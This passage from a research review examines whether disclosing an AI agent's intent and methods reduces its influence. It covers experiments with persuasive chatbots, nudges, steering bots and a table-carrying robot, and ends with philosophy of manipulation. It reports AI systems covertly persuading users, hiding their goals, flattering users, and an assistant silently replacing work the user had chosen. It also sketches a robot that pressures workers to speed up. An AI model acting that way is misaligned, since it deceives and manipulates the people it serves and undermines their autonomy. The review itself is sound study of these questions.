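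People also seemed to use different strategies with the AI than with a human partner. The researchers estimated which strategy best fitted each person's choices. With a human partner, the most common was tit-for-tat (40% of people), which copies the partner's last move. With the AI, it was unconditional cooperation (40%, against 15% with a human). The AI rarely defected first, so there is little evidence of how these people would have responded if it had. If the estimates are right, many people playing with the AI were vulnerable to an agent that cooperates at first and exploits them later.

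This experiment can't show the effect of disclosure, because everyone who played with the AI knew it was an AI. The comparison with human partners is also confounded, because the human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while the people who chatted with the AI before every round played in Lancaster and had 120 seconds. The AI kept no memory between games, so it could not learn about a person over the session and steer them accordingly.

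Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, varied what people knew about their partners. In the study, 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with chat, changing partners each round. Some students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", while others knew only that they could be either. The agents ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and had one of three personas: selfish, cooperative or fair. Agents with the fair persona balanced their own interest against the common interest, slightly favouring their own.

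Among students who knew whether their partner was a human or an agent, the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. The selfish and cooperative agents got less, even though the cooperative agents always kept their promises and the fair agents sometimes broke theirs. Wang and colleagues report the same main results among students who did not know. In this experiment, disclosing the agents' identity did not stop the fair agents from getting people to cooperate.

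The agents also had instructions to work out the best pair of moves and write persuasive messages to bring it about. The students in the informed group knew that they were talking to a machine, but not that it had instructions to persuade them. That omission may matter a good deal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that left out persuasive intent had no effect, while adding the intent and the practices behind it roughly halved the persuasion.

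Knowing that a partner is a bot can also affect people who never meet the bot. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 participants that they were interacting with either a bot or a human. Those with a bot cooperated less, both with the bot and later with a new human partner. The bot's behavior also carried over to the next human interaction, with tit-for-tat bots making people more cooperative and uncooperative bots making them less so.

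### Bots that influence people in the open

One group experiment went beyond disclosing identity and showed people which suggestions came from bots. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) put people into networks of 16 for 30 rounds. In each round, a person could pay 5 cents per neighbor to give each neighbor 10 cents, or pay nothing. In groups without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1% to 36.4%.

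The researchers then gave each person a bot as an extra neighbor. The most successful bots offered people the chance to cut a tie with someone who had just defected, and cooperation in those groups rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. In groups whose bots instead offered new ties to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%.

In the original conditions, people did not know that there were bots in the game. Shirado and Christakis added a condition with eight groups in which they revealed which neighbors were bots and which options the bots had suggested. The bots still raised cooperation. Eight groups are too few to rule out a moderate loss of influence, but the result is plausible because a cooperator pays 5 cents a round for each neighbor and gets nothing back from one who defects, so cutting the tie saves money whoever suggests it.

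Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to open steering. People saw each suggestion as it was made and could decline it. They were not told that the suggestions were meant to raise cooperation in the whole group by isolating defectors, though an attentive player could have guessed this.

*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews related work and describes a similar result for coordination. Bots that behave slightly at random can move a group out of a poor arrangement, even when people know they are dealing with machines. But groups with identifiable bots that merely cooperate do no better than groups of humans alone. An openly identified bot therefore seems to need some way of being useful beyond setting a good example.

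### What people know about an AI teammate

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to method disclosure, although its AI agent was not steering anyone. Sixty people worked with the agent in a fast-paced surveillance task. Beforehand, some read documentation about the agent, some trained with it and some did neither. Those who read the documentation were the fastest to adopt strategies that suited the agent, but they also became more cautious, which kept them from high scores. Those who trained with the agent worked out much of the same information for themselves and took more risks, but said they understood its internal processes less well.

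Documentation can therefore change behavior for reasons that have little to do with its content. For example, a person may carry the table more hesitantly just because they have read a page of technical detail about HERB's strategy. Knowing more may also improve people's opinion of a collaboration without improving their performance, which is what *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found when beliefs about teammates' goals were shared.

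In other recent studies, agents influenced people, but the researchers did not vary disclosure. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), 224 students worked in groups of three, and in about two-thirds of the groups one member was secretly an AI with either a supportive or a contrarian persona. The students learned this only at the end.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a self-driving car that tracks whether a human driver expects it to yield and acts to shape that expectation. Thirty people drove in a simulator, completing 20 merges with each of three versions of the car. One version was always easy to read and another was always hard to read. The third was easy to read by default but became hard to read when fewer than 60% of its last five merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to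 yield.

Drivers exploited the readable car more and more as they got used to it. The switching car limited this about as well as the unreadable one, and drivers trusted it more. Median trust ratings out of 7 were 5 for the readable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unreadable car. Mun and colleagues varied how the car behaved rather than what drivers knew about it, but their switching rule shows how much method disclosure could matter. A driver who knew the rule could block the car two times out of five without setting off the first trigger, as long as they let it in the other three times. Beyond that, they would only have to avoid looking as if they expected the car to yield.

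### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people a learning agent that steers them over many sessions and explained its strategy to a random half of them. The table task would suit such an experiment well. Everyone can see that HERB is a robot, so identity disclosure would not confuse the results. The participants would form three groups:

- one group works with the steering HERB and reads a note that discloses both its intent and its method;
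- a second group works with the same robot and reads a note of equal length about its battery and grip;
- a third group reads the battery note and works with the baseline agent.

The third group shows how much steering changes people. The notes are the same length to control for the side effects of documentation that Bowers and colleagues found. Neither note should mention the sensor, because the experiment then couldn't separate the effect of knowing HERB's strategy from the effect of knowing a good reason to go along with it. A fourth group could be told only about the sensor, to test whether a plain explanation makes the steering unnecessary. A short quiz after the first session would check that people had understood their note.

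The experiment would have to be much larger than most robot studies, and much of it might have to run online. In the original table experiment, steering had an effect of about 31 percentage points. If disclosure removed the whole effect, about 36 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If disclosure only halved the effect, the experiment would need about 160 people per group.

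The main measure would be how often people switch after a disagreement. HERB's choices would distort this, because it stops disagreeing with people it has classed as stubborn. The researchers should therefore schedule a few disagreements that are the same for everyone, some in open rooms and some in narrow doorways, to see whether informed partners manipulate HERB's estimate of α. They should also record how quickly and safely each pair gets the table out, since people who switch less often may still do the job just as well.

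Before each scheduled disagreement, the person could predict which way HERB will turn. These predictions would measure anticipation more directly than the rating Mun and colleagues used, though their questions about trust and comfort would be worth repeating. Biswas and colleagues asked players how adaptive and how proactive their AI partner seemed. The same questions could show whether people who don't know about the steering think HERB is adapting to them.

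The last few sessions should take place without steering, to see what people have learned. One reason to check comes from *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), in which people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant, either alone or with a computer or robot that gave advice and explanations on request. When tested afterwards, those who had learned alone knew more about the task, although there were only 11 of them. In the table task, people could finish by carrying a table with a human colleague, which would show whether they still use a habit they learned from HERB.

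Half of the second group could read the strategy note late, for example at session twenty of thirty, to test whether disclosure still has an effect once the habit has formed. At the end, the researchers would explain the whole experiment to all participants and offer them a few more paid sessions, with the steering on or off as each person prefers.

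## Experiments on disclosed nudges and disclosed AI persuasion

Researchers in two other fields have run the comparison that is missing for robots, though with simpler kinds of influence. For about a decade, some have added notices to nudges, such as pre-ticked boxes on forms, to see whether people still go along with them. More recently, others have put labels and warnings on AI chatbots that try to change people's minds. The results seem to conflict. Nudges work about as well when people know about them, but one chatbot lost half its influence when people could read its instructions.

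### Disclosed nudges

A nudge changes people's behavior by changing the setting in which they choose, without paying them or seriously limiting their options. Most of the experiments use a default, which is the option people get if they do nothing. For example, a charity might tick the donation box on its form in advance and leave people free to untick it.

In 2009, the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that people should be able to unmask a nudge if they wish, but he suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". One reason to expect this is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Someone who notices a pre-ticked box may untick it to show that nobody else decides for them. A notice disclosing the default could also weaken it by making people think about a form they would otherwise have clicked through. But people may read the notice as a recommendation, which would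 strengthen the default.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. These covered 15,855 participants and supplied 117 effect sizes, 55 for behavior and the rest for perceptions, reactions and intentions. On average, people went along with a nudge slightly more when it was disclosed, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). An effect of this size would raise acceptance of a default from 50% when hidden to about 55% when disclosed. Disclosure had no significant effect on perceptions, reactions or intentions.

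The increase is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis, *‘Fear of the Light’?* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2023), covered 19 studies and found no difference. In the 2025 data, small studies tended to report the largest effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. Two statistical corrections for this reduce the effect to roughly zero, while a third raises it to 0.40. In the experiments that also had a no-nudge group, disclosed and hidden nudges did not differ significantly.

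Bruns and colleagues also looked for conditions that change the effect of a notice. The effect was 0.13 in online studies and 0.01 in laboratory studies, and 0.16 for nudges that rearrange the options, as defaults do, and −0.06 for nudges that supply information. The largest effect, 0.23, came from a mixed group of studies outside health, the environment, food and charity. The larger figure in each comparison is significantly above zero, but the differences between the categories are not significant, so the data don't establish that notices work better online or with defaults. Several notices in the mixed group included an explicit request to help the researchers, which may account for much of that group's effect.

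### Whether people took in the notice

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed much of the same research and agrees that nudges generally still work when disclosed, but doubts that we can learn much from this about nudges outside the laboratory. Defaults accounted for 103 of the 117 effect sizes in the 2025 analysis. Only two of the studies took place in the field, where the notices made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations). The stakes were usually low, such as a few minutes of extra work or part of a small bonus. People may not mind a disclosed influence when so little is at stake.

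The participants also had reasons to please whoever was nudging them. In most of the experiments with real choices, that person was the researcher, and the most common request was to answer extra survey questions for free. Participants on crowdwork sites depend on researchers to approve their work. A notice that draws attention to the default therefore also shows them what the researcher wants. In one experiment by Paunov and colleagues, the notice had its own effect, which was nominally larger than that of the default.

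Many people also don't understand the notices. Michaelsen cites several experiments in which about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. Others notice the nudge without being told. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a notice and almost 60% did with one, so the notice changed the awareness of only about a quarter of participants. Even if knowing about a default strongly affected those people, the average for the whole group would change much less.

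In some experiments, contrary to the general pattern, disclosure weakened the nudge. Gråd and colleagues used a default to get people to donate part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and the share who donated fell from 62% to 50% when a notice explained the default. In an experiment with lotteries, people who had read a notice were less influenced by information about what others chose. But Michaelsen argues that if disclosure regularly provoked strong resistance, the many experiments on disclosed nudges would have found it.

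### Showing people a chatbot's instructions

The clearest result on AI persuasion comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each chat about one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, which ran on a 2026 OpenAI model and presented itself as outreach from a campaign for the policy. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to mention this goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

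Participants were randomly assigned to three groups before the chat. One group read nothing about the chatbot. The second saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI, which a banner repeated during the chat. The third saw the same card with three additions: a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", together with the position it would argue for; the wording of its main instructions, including the one to conceal its goal; and a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinion. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it couldn't adjust to informed partners, unlike the bot in the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues.

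Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the full notice. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the label made a difference of 0.06 points, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. The full notice reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

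The label added little information, because 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they had talked with an AI. Almost 30% of them mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the effect of the full notice through persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them and of the tactics used. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the theory in 1994, proposing that people who recognize an attempt to persuade them respond to it more critically. After the chat, people who had seen the full notice agreed more strongly than the label group that their partner had been trying to influence them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated the chatbot as more manipulative (0.62 points) and said they had argued against it more in their heads (0.49 points). The transcripts are consistent with these answers. Phrases such as "I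 doubt" or "not convinced" appeared in 15.5% of the full-notice group's chats, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups.

Reactance theory also predicts anger, because people dislike having their freedom threatened. But anger rose by 0.13 points, which was not significant, and average anger stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group. The notice seems to have made people more critical without making them angry. But participants answered the questions about arguing and anger after rating their opinions the second time, so arguing back may not have caused the smaller shift. Some people may have inferred that they had argued because they hadn't changed their minds.

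About half of the chatbot's influence remained despite the notice. The chatbot made roughly two checkable factual claims per message, and a new fact can reasonably change someone's view of a policy even if they know why the chatbot mentioned it. Also, only 79% of people recalled the notice afterwards, so some had missed or forgotten it. The researchers estimate that the notice reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who did take it in.

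For a designer deciding what to disclose, the experiment's main limitation is that the card combined intent disclosure with method disclosure. The card also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which alone may make people distrust it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these disclosures. A notice for HERB would have no such instruction to reveal, so HERB might lose less of its influence.

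People who read the full notice found the supposed campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for organizations that used them.

### Labels and warnings in other AI experiments

An AI label can fail to make a written message less persuasive, even when readers didn't already know that an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. In this last group, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and nearly 95% believed it. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points, and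 the label made no significant difference. Readers who know that an AI wrote an argument still don't know which way it is slanted or whether it is wrong.

People do respond to a warning that an AI is biased toward the political party they oppose. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the consensus view among economists while staying truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favored by the party they opposed. In the strongest version of the warning, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

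Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the misconception altogether from 34% to 22%. In the transcripts, people who had read the warning wrote more and argued more but weren't measurably more dismissive, which suggests that they engaged with the chatbot's case in order to resist it. The chatbot's correction was truthful, so a warning that lowers an AI's influence can leave people with less accurate beliefs. Whether such a warning still respects their autonomy better is a separate question.

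A warning about money had less effect in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. For payments of 50 units, the first fund is better, since 91% of 48 is more than 97% of 44. For payments of 100 units, the second is better. The index's growth doesn't affect this comparison, so every participant had a correct choice regardless of their attitude to risk.

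Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. Others used a chatbot that promoted one of the funds, selected at random. Of these, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34% did when it promoted the worse one. Another group was told that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a person playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on the participant's choice. In this group, 90% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 35% did when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest therefore made no significant difference.

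These investors did not learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus, although they could have guessed it was the one the chatbot recommended. The experiment shows that a general statement of a conflict of interest may achieve nothing, but it didn't test a specific notice such as "this chatbot will recommend fund A whether or not it suits you". The researchers ran the groups on different days, which makes small differences between the groups harder to interpret.

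*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a real catalog. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Without disclosure, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% did when it actively promoted them. When the chatbot promoted the books but people were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one, 55.5% still chose one.

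The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not significant, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 1. Promotion added 34.4 points compared with the neutral chatbot, so the notice may have removed between none and a third of that effect. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the 28% loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent from shoppers reduced its influence more than disclosure did. Only 40.7% of shoppers in that condition chose a sponsored book, presumably because the chatbot had to promote the books more gently. Many participants also failed to connect the labels with the chatbot's behavior. When Salvi and colleagues asked them whether the system had been biased and which books it had favored, their average accuracy was 18% without the labels and only 35% with them.

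Warnings can also lower people's opinion of an AI without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that treats whatever the user did as reasonable and justified. In some conditions, a banner above the chat warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another version added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A plain AI label had no detectable effect. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes a similar result from another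 experiment, in which people trusted flattering advice more if they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them equally either way.

The title of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues slightly overstates its results. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. The confidence intervals for both warnings' effects on how right people felt include a benefit slightly larger than that. The warnings could therefore have a small protective effect, though probably not one as large as the 0.25 standard deviations for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full notice.

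### Why the results differ

The experiments measured influence in different units, such as points on an opinion scale and percentage points of book choices, so the table shows the share of the AI's influence that disappeared when people received the notice. For books, influence is the difference from the neutral chatbot. For funds, it is the gap in correct choices between people whose chatbot promoted the better fund and people whose chatbot promoted the worse one. The flattery experiment has no entry because everyone in it talked with the flattering chatbot, so there is no baseline.

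| Experiment | What people learned | Did they learn the direction? | Influence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label | Their partner is an AI | No | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full notice | The chatbot's goal, position and instructions | Yes | About 50% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI leans toward the other party | Roughly | 28% |
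| Greubel and colleagues | The bank may gain from their choice | No | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes the labeled books | Yes | 17%, not significant |

What a notice tells people clearly matters. None of the notices that left out the direction of the influence had a detectable effect, and the two that clearly reduced influence both gave people some idea of the direction. A person who doesn't know which way an adviser leans can't easily correct for it. But knowing the direction isn't enough by itself. People who read the sycophancy warning knew that the chatbot leaned toward agreeing with them, and many people who read a notice about a default knew which option it favored.

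Part of the difference may come from whether people welcome the aim. In an experiment by Steffel and colleagues that Michaelsen describes, people imagined choosing features for an apartment. Disclosing the default reduced how often they chose luxury features but not environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps people who learned of the nudge didn't mind being steered toward something they approved of. The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment wanted a book, and a sponsored one could suit them well. When offered a dollar instead of their book, those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep it. In the flattery experiment, the chatbot supported what people already wanted to believe.

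The political experiments fit this explanation less well. If people mainly resist unwelcome aims, the full notice should have provoked more resistance among opponents of a policy than among its supporters. Opponents did argue more and get angrier, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not find that the notice significantly widened this gap. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning worked whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's party. The investors presumably didn't want a worse fund, yet they chose one on the advice of the bank's chatbot. People can only be put off by an unwelcome aim if they recognize it, and these investors had no easy way to tell good advice from bad.

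Another possibility is that people need time to argue back. In both experiments where a notice clearly reduced influence, people had a conversation and argued more after reading the notice. But people in the flattery experiment had eight turns, more than in either of those, and the warnings still had no clear effect. None of these experiments varied the time available while keeping the notice the same, so they can't show what would happen if people had to respond within a second, as they often must when carrying a table.

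Having something to argue against may matter more than having time. When a chatbot argues for a policy, a suspicious person can question its claims. A default works by being easier than the alternative, without making any claims, and knowing this doesn't make the alternative easier. Flattery contains claims, but the person would have to argue against their own side of the story. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this feeling may be how flattery influences people. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it is a conjecture because none of these researchers compared an argument with a default under the same notice.

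The experiments may also exaggerate the contrast. In the nudge studies, a participant who wanted to please the researcher had a reason to accept the default, and a notice made this easier. In the chatbot study, the card was marked "Important" and warned that the chatbot would try to change people's opinions, which a participant eager to please might well have taken as a hint to resist. The wish to please could therefore make notices appear to weaken nudges little, if at all, and chatbot persuasion a lot. Differences in attention also add to the contrast, since 79% of people remembered the chatbot notice, while about half or fewer understood many of the nudge notices.

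### From opinions to habits learned through action

Nearly all of these experiments measured one choice or one opinion, within minutes of the notice. By contrast, a person who carries tables with HERB over thirty sessions learns a habit by acting and seeing what happens. Conversations can affect later behavior too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) links talking with a flattering AI to lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions. But it is harder to notice that someone is influencing you through actions than through words.

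*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) provides some evidence of this. In one condition, an AI assistant replaced the work the person had decided on with something else, without saying so. On average, people rated it 2.4 for trying to change their minds, about the same as an assistant that did as they asked (2.6). Four versions that raised the matter openly scored between 3.9 and 4.6. People therefore had little persuasion knowledge when the assistant worked against their decision without arguing.

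Comments from the table experiment support the same conclusion, since several participants attributed the robot's behavior to a limitation of the machine when it was partly a plan to change their own behavior. HERB's partner would therefore learn more from a notice about the steering than people learned from the chatbot notice, because those people already half suspected that a campaign's chatbot was meant to persuade them. Disclosure might therefore affect a robot's influence more than a chatbot's.

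However, HERB's partner has less to dispute, because holding out takes time whether or not the person knows why HERB is insisting. HERB's insistence resembles a default in that it makes one option easier than another, so it may still work fairly well after disclosure. HERB's spoken claim to know the best way resembles the chatbot's messages, because the person can doubt it. If this comparison is right, disclosure should weaken the effect of HERB's claim more than the effect of its insistence.

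The effect of a notice is even harder to predict over repeated sessions. Suppose a notice halves a person's α from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers the chance of switching within three disagreements from 78% to 49%. If HERB tries again in the next two sessions, with three disagreements in each, the model predicts that 87% of people with the lower α will have switched by the end of the third. A notice that greatly reduces steering on the first day could then make little difference by session thirty. In the repeated table trials, however, few of the people who held out at first switched later, fewer than the model predicts. A notice that persuades someone to hold out at the start may therefore have a lasting effect.

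The notice may also become less effective over time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people could get used to an intent disclosure they see repeatedly. A person who is shown the same warning before every table task may have stopped reading it by the fifth session, while still learning from every turn of the table.

There is a little evidence on late disclosure. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let participants reconsider whether to keep their book or take the dollar. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping them fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third, so most people who had wanted their book still did. The drop was just as large among those who had seen the warning and labels from the start, which suggests that many had not connected the labels with their own choice. Giving up a book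 is much easier than relearning how to turn a table, so a late notice might do even less to change a habit.

These results are a reason to plan for a partial loss of influence in the missing table experiment. The strongest chatbot notice removed about half of the effect, and most others removed less. If disclosure weakened HERB's steering by a similar amount, the experiment would need the larger design, with about 160 people per group.

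## Whether disclosure makes steering legitimate

Even if the missing experiment showed that HERB's steering works just as well on people who know about it, that would not show that HERB's owner has the right to steer them. A mugger who shows a knife and asks for a wallet has disclosed both intent and method, but still has no right to the wallet.

Two hypothetical robots help separate the issues. The task robot is HERB as described earlier, whose steering benefits both sides. The throughput robot has the same planner, but its owner rewards it for the number of tables moved per shift, and it steers its partner's pace. When the partner slows down, the robot won't move at the slower pace, and the table stalls. It accepts the slower pace only with people whose estimated α is low. After a month, the partner has a sore back and moves 24 tables a shift instead of 20 for the same pay.

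Before the first session, each owner gives the partner a page that accurately describes the robot's aim and method. The throughput robot's partner reads that the robot will get them used to a faster pace, that the owner wants more tables moved, and that the robot keeps an estimate of how readily the partner gives in. Something still seems wrong with this robot even after the disclosure, but philosophers disagree about whether the problem is manipulation.

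### If hiding is the wrong, telling is the cure

The simplest argument for disclosure comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying. By contrast, people usually know when someone is persuading them by offering reasons to weigh, or coercing them by removing every reasonable option but one.

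Most of the many influences on people don't feel like manipulation. Susser and colleagues explain that this is because people can usually notice an influence, allow for it and still make up their own minds. A hidden influence prevents this. It can lead people toward ends they haven't chosen, or have them act for reasons that aren't really theirs. The harm is to the way they decide, so even a well-meaning person who manipulates a friend into eating better does some harm, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

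If hiding is what makes manipulation wrong, telling the partner about the steering removes the wrong. How much the owner has to disclose depends on how manipulation is defined. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing a chatbot's tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Under that definition, disclosing the objective would mostly be enough. Susser and colleagues ask for more, because they think people need to know who is influencing them, by what strategies and why. They doubt that ordinary notices can achieve this, since a short notice leaves out what matters and a full one is too much to take in.

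This fuller disclosure fixes a fault in the table experiment, where some participants thought HERB could not move backwards. A partner who has understood the page does not have this false belief, so on this account neither the task robot nor the throughput robot manipulates its partner. The throughput robot's partner could still call it exploitative, or coercive if they are not in a position to refuse, but they would need an argument that doesn't depend on concealment.

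Even with disclosure, some of the steering may stay hidden. The partner knows that some disagreements are tests, but not whether the present one is. People also stop noticing equipment they use every day, as Susser and colleagues point out about phones and websites, so by session thirty the partner may keep up with the robot without thinking about the disclosure page. Susser and colleagues' definition is lenient here, because someone who once read the page could recall it if they asked themselves why they were walking so fast. But disclosure was meant to help the partner deliberate, and an influence they don't think about plays no part in their deliberation.

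### The open guilt trip

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be open. He uses a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father Mike considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see that he wants her to feel guilty, and she cancels. Klenk adds a digital example, in which an expert in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reached her, but still begins to doubt her plans not to have children.

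Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases someone has usually tried to hide a tactic and failed. They would describe a person who often does this as manipulative, but would say the manipulation succeeds only if the target doesn't notice it. This reply doesn't fit Mike well, since he hides nothing and still gets what he wants. Targets also easily notice nagging and peer pressure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats as common forms of manipulation.

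Janice has a complaint against Mike even if all of these count as pressure rather than manipulation, and he couldn't answer it by pointing out that she knew what he was doing.

### Faulty feelings and giving in

The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation doesn't mention hiding. He defined manipulation as trying to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Disclosure corrects false beliefs about what the influencer is up to. It is much less reliable with feelings, because a person can know that someone is playing on their guilt and still feel guilty. Similarly, the warnings about flattering chatbots lowered people's trust without clearly changing how right they felt they were.

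The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer's own standards count, so Mike is not manipulating Janice, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. If the standards are objective, he is manipulating her as long as her guilt is out of proportion. For a robot, the relevant standards in the 1996 version would presumably be its owner's, so a robot that shamed slow workers would not be manipulating them if its owner sincerely believed they should be ashamed.

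The task robot passes on either version, because its partner comes to believe, correctly, that the job goes better when HERB can see the doorway. The throughput robot may pass too, if stalling is all it does. But the owner might add a screen that shows the partner's tally beside that of the fastest worker in the building. Even if the numbers are accurate and the page explains why they are there, the robot is openly manipulating its partner if the comparison makes a reasonable pace feel like a failing.

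Stalling and nagging are harder for this account to explain, because a parent worn down by nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended the theory to cover them. The newer version counts pressure as manipulation when it works by getting people to act against their own better judgment (akrasia).

Suppose two people have read the page and work with the throughput robot. One weighs a sore back against the nuisance of stalled tables and decides that going faster is worth it. The other believes they should keep to their own pace, but gives in at the third stall to end the awkwardness. The robot treats both the same way, but it manipulates only the second person, who gives in against their own judgment. An owner could estimate how common this is by asking people, away from the robot, what pace they want to keep, and then watching whether they keep it. The philosopher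 Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through weakness of will, and whether the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation feels like a violation.

Stalling also acts on the partner's situation more than on their mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses Joel Rudinow's case of a man called Smith, who asks a psychiatric clinic for a bed. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, and he gets his bed. Smith deceived the police, who believed that he was a suicide risk, but he had told the admitting officer his aim and method in advance. His plan never depended on the officer's ignorance, so disclosure gave the officer no protection. A person holding one end of a table that won't move until they speed up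 is in much the same position as the officer. Noggle leaves open whether changing someone's situation and changing their mind are one phenomenon or two that are both called manipulation.

### Influence chosen without regard to reasons

Klenk locates the fault in how the influencer chooses the method. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a means without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this indifference because his earlier word, carelessness, suggested that manipulators are sloppy, when they may plan with great care. On this account, a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because they win elections is manipulating them. The account also covers software that has no intentions, such as a video recommender that selects whatever keeps people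 watching.

HERB's calculation of expected reward never favors a move because it would show the partner why one turn is better. The task robot therefore manipulates its partner, even if a page discloses its aim and method. Explaining the sensor might not be manipulative, provided the designers chose the explanation because it gives the partner a reason. Klenk suggests asking whether designers would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons to anyone, and they clearly would still have used stalling.

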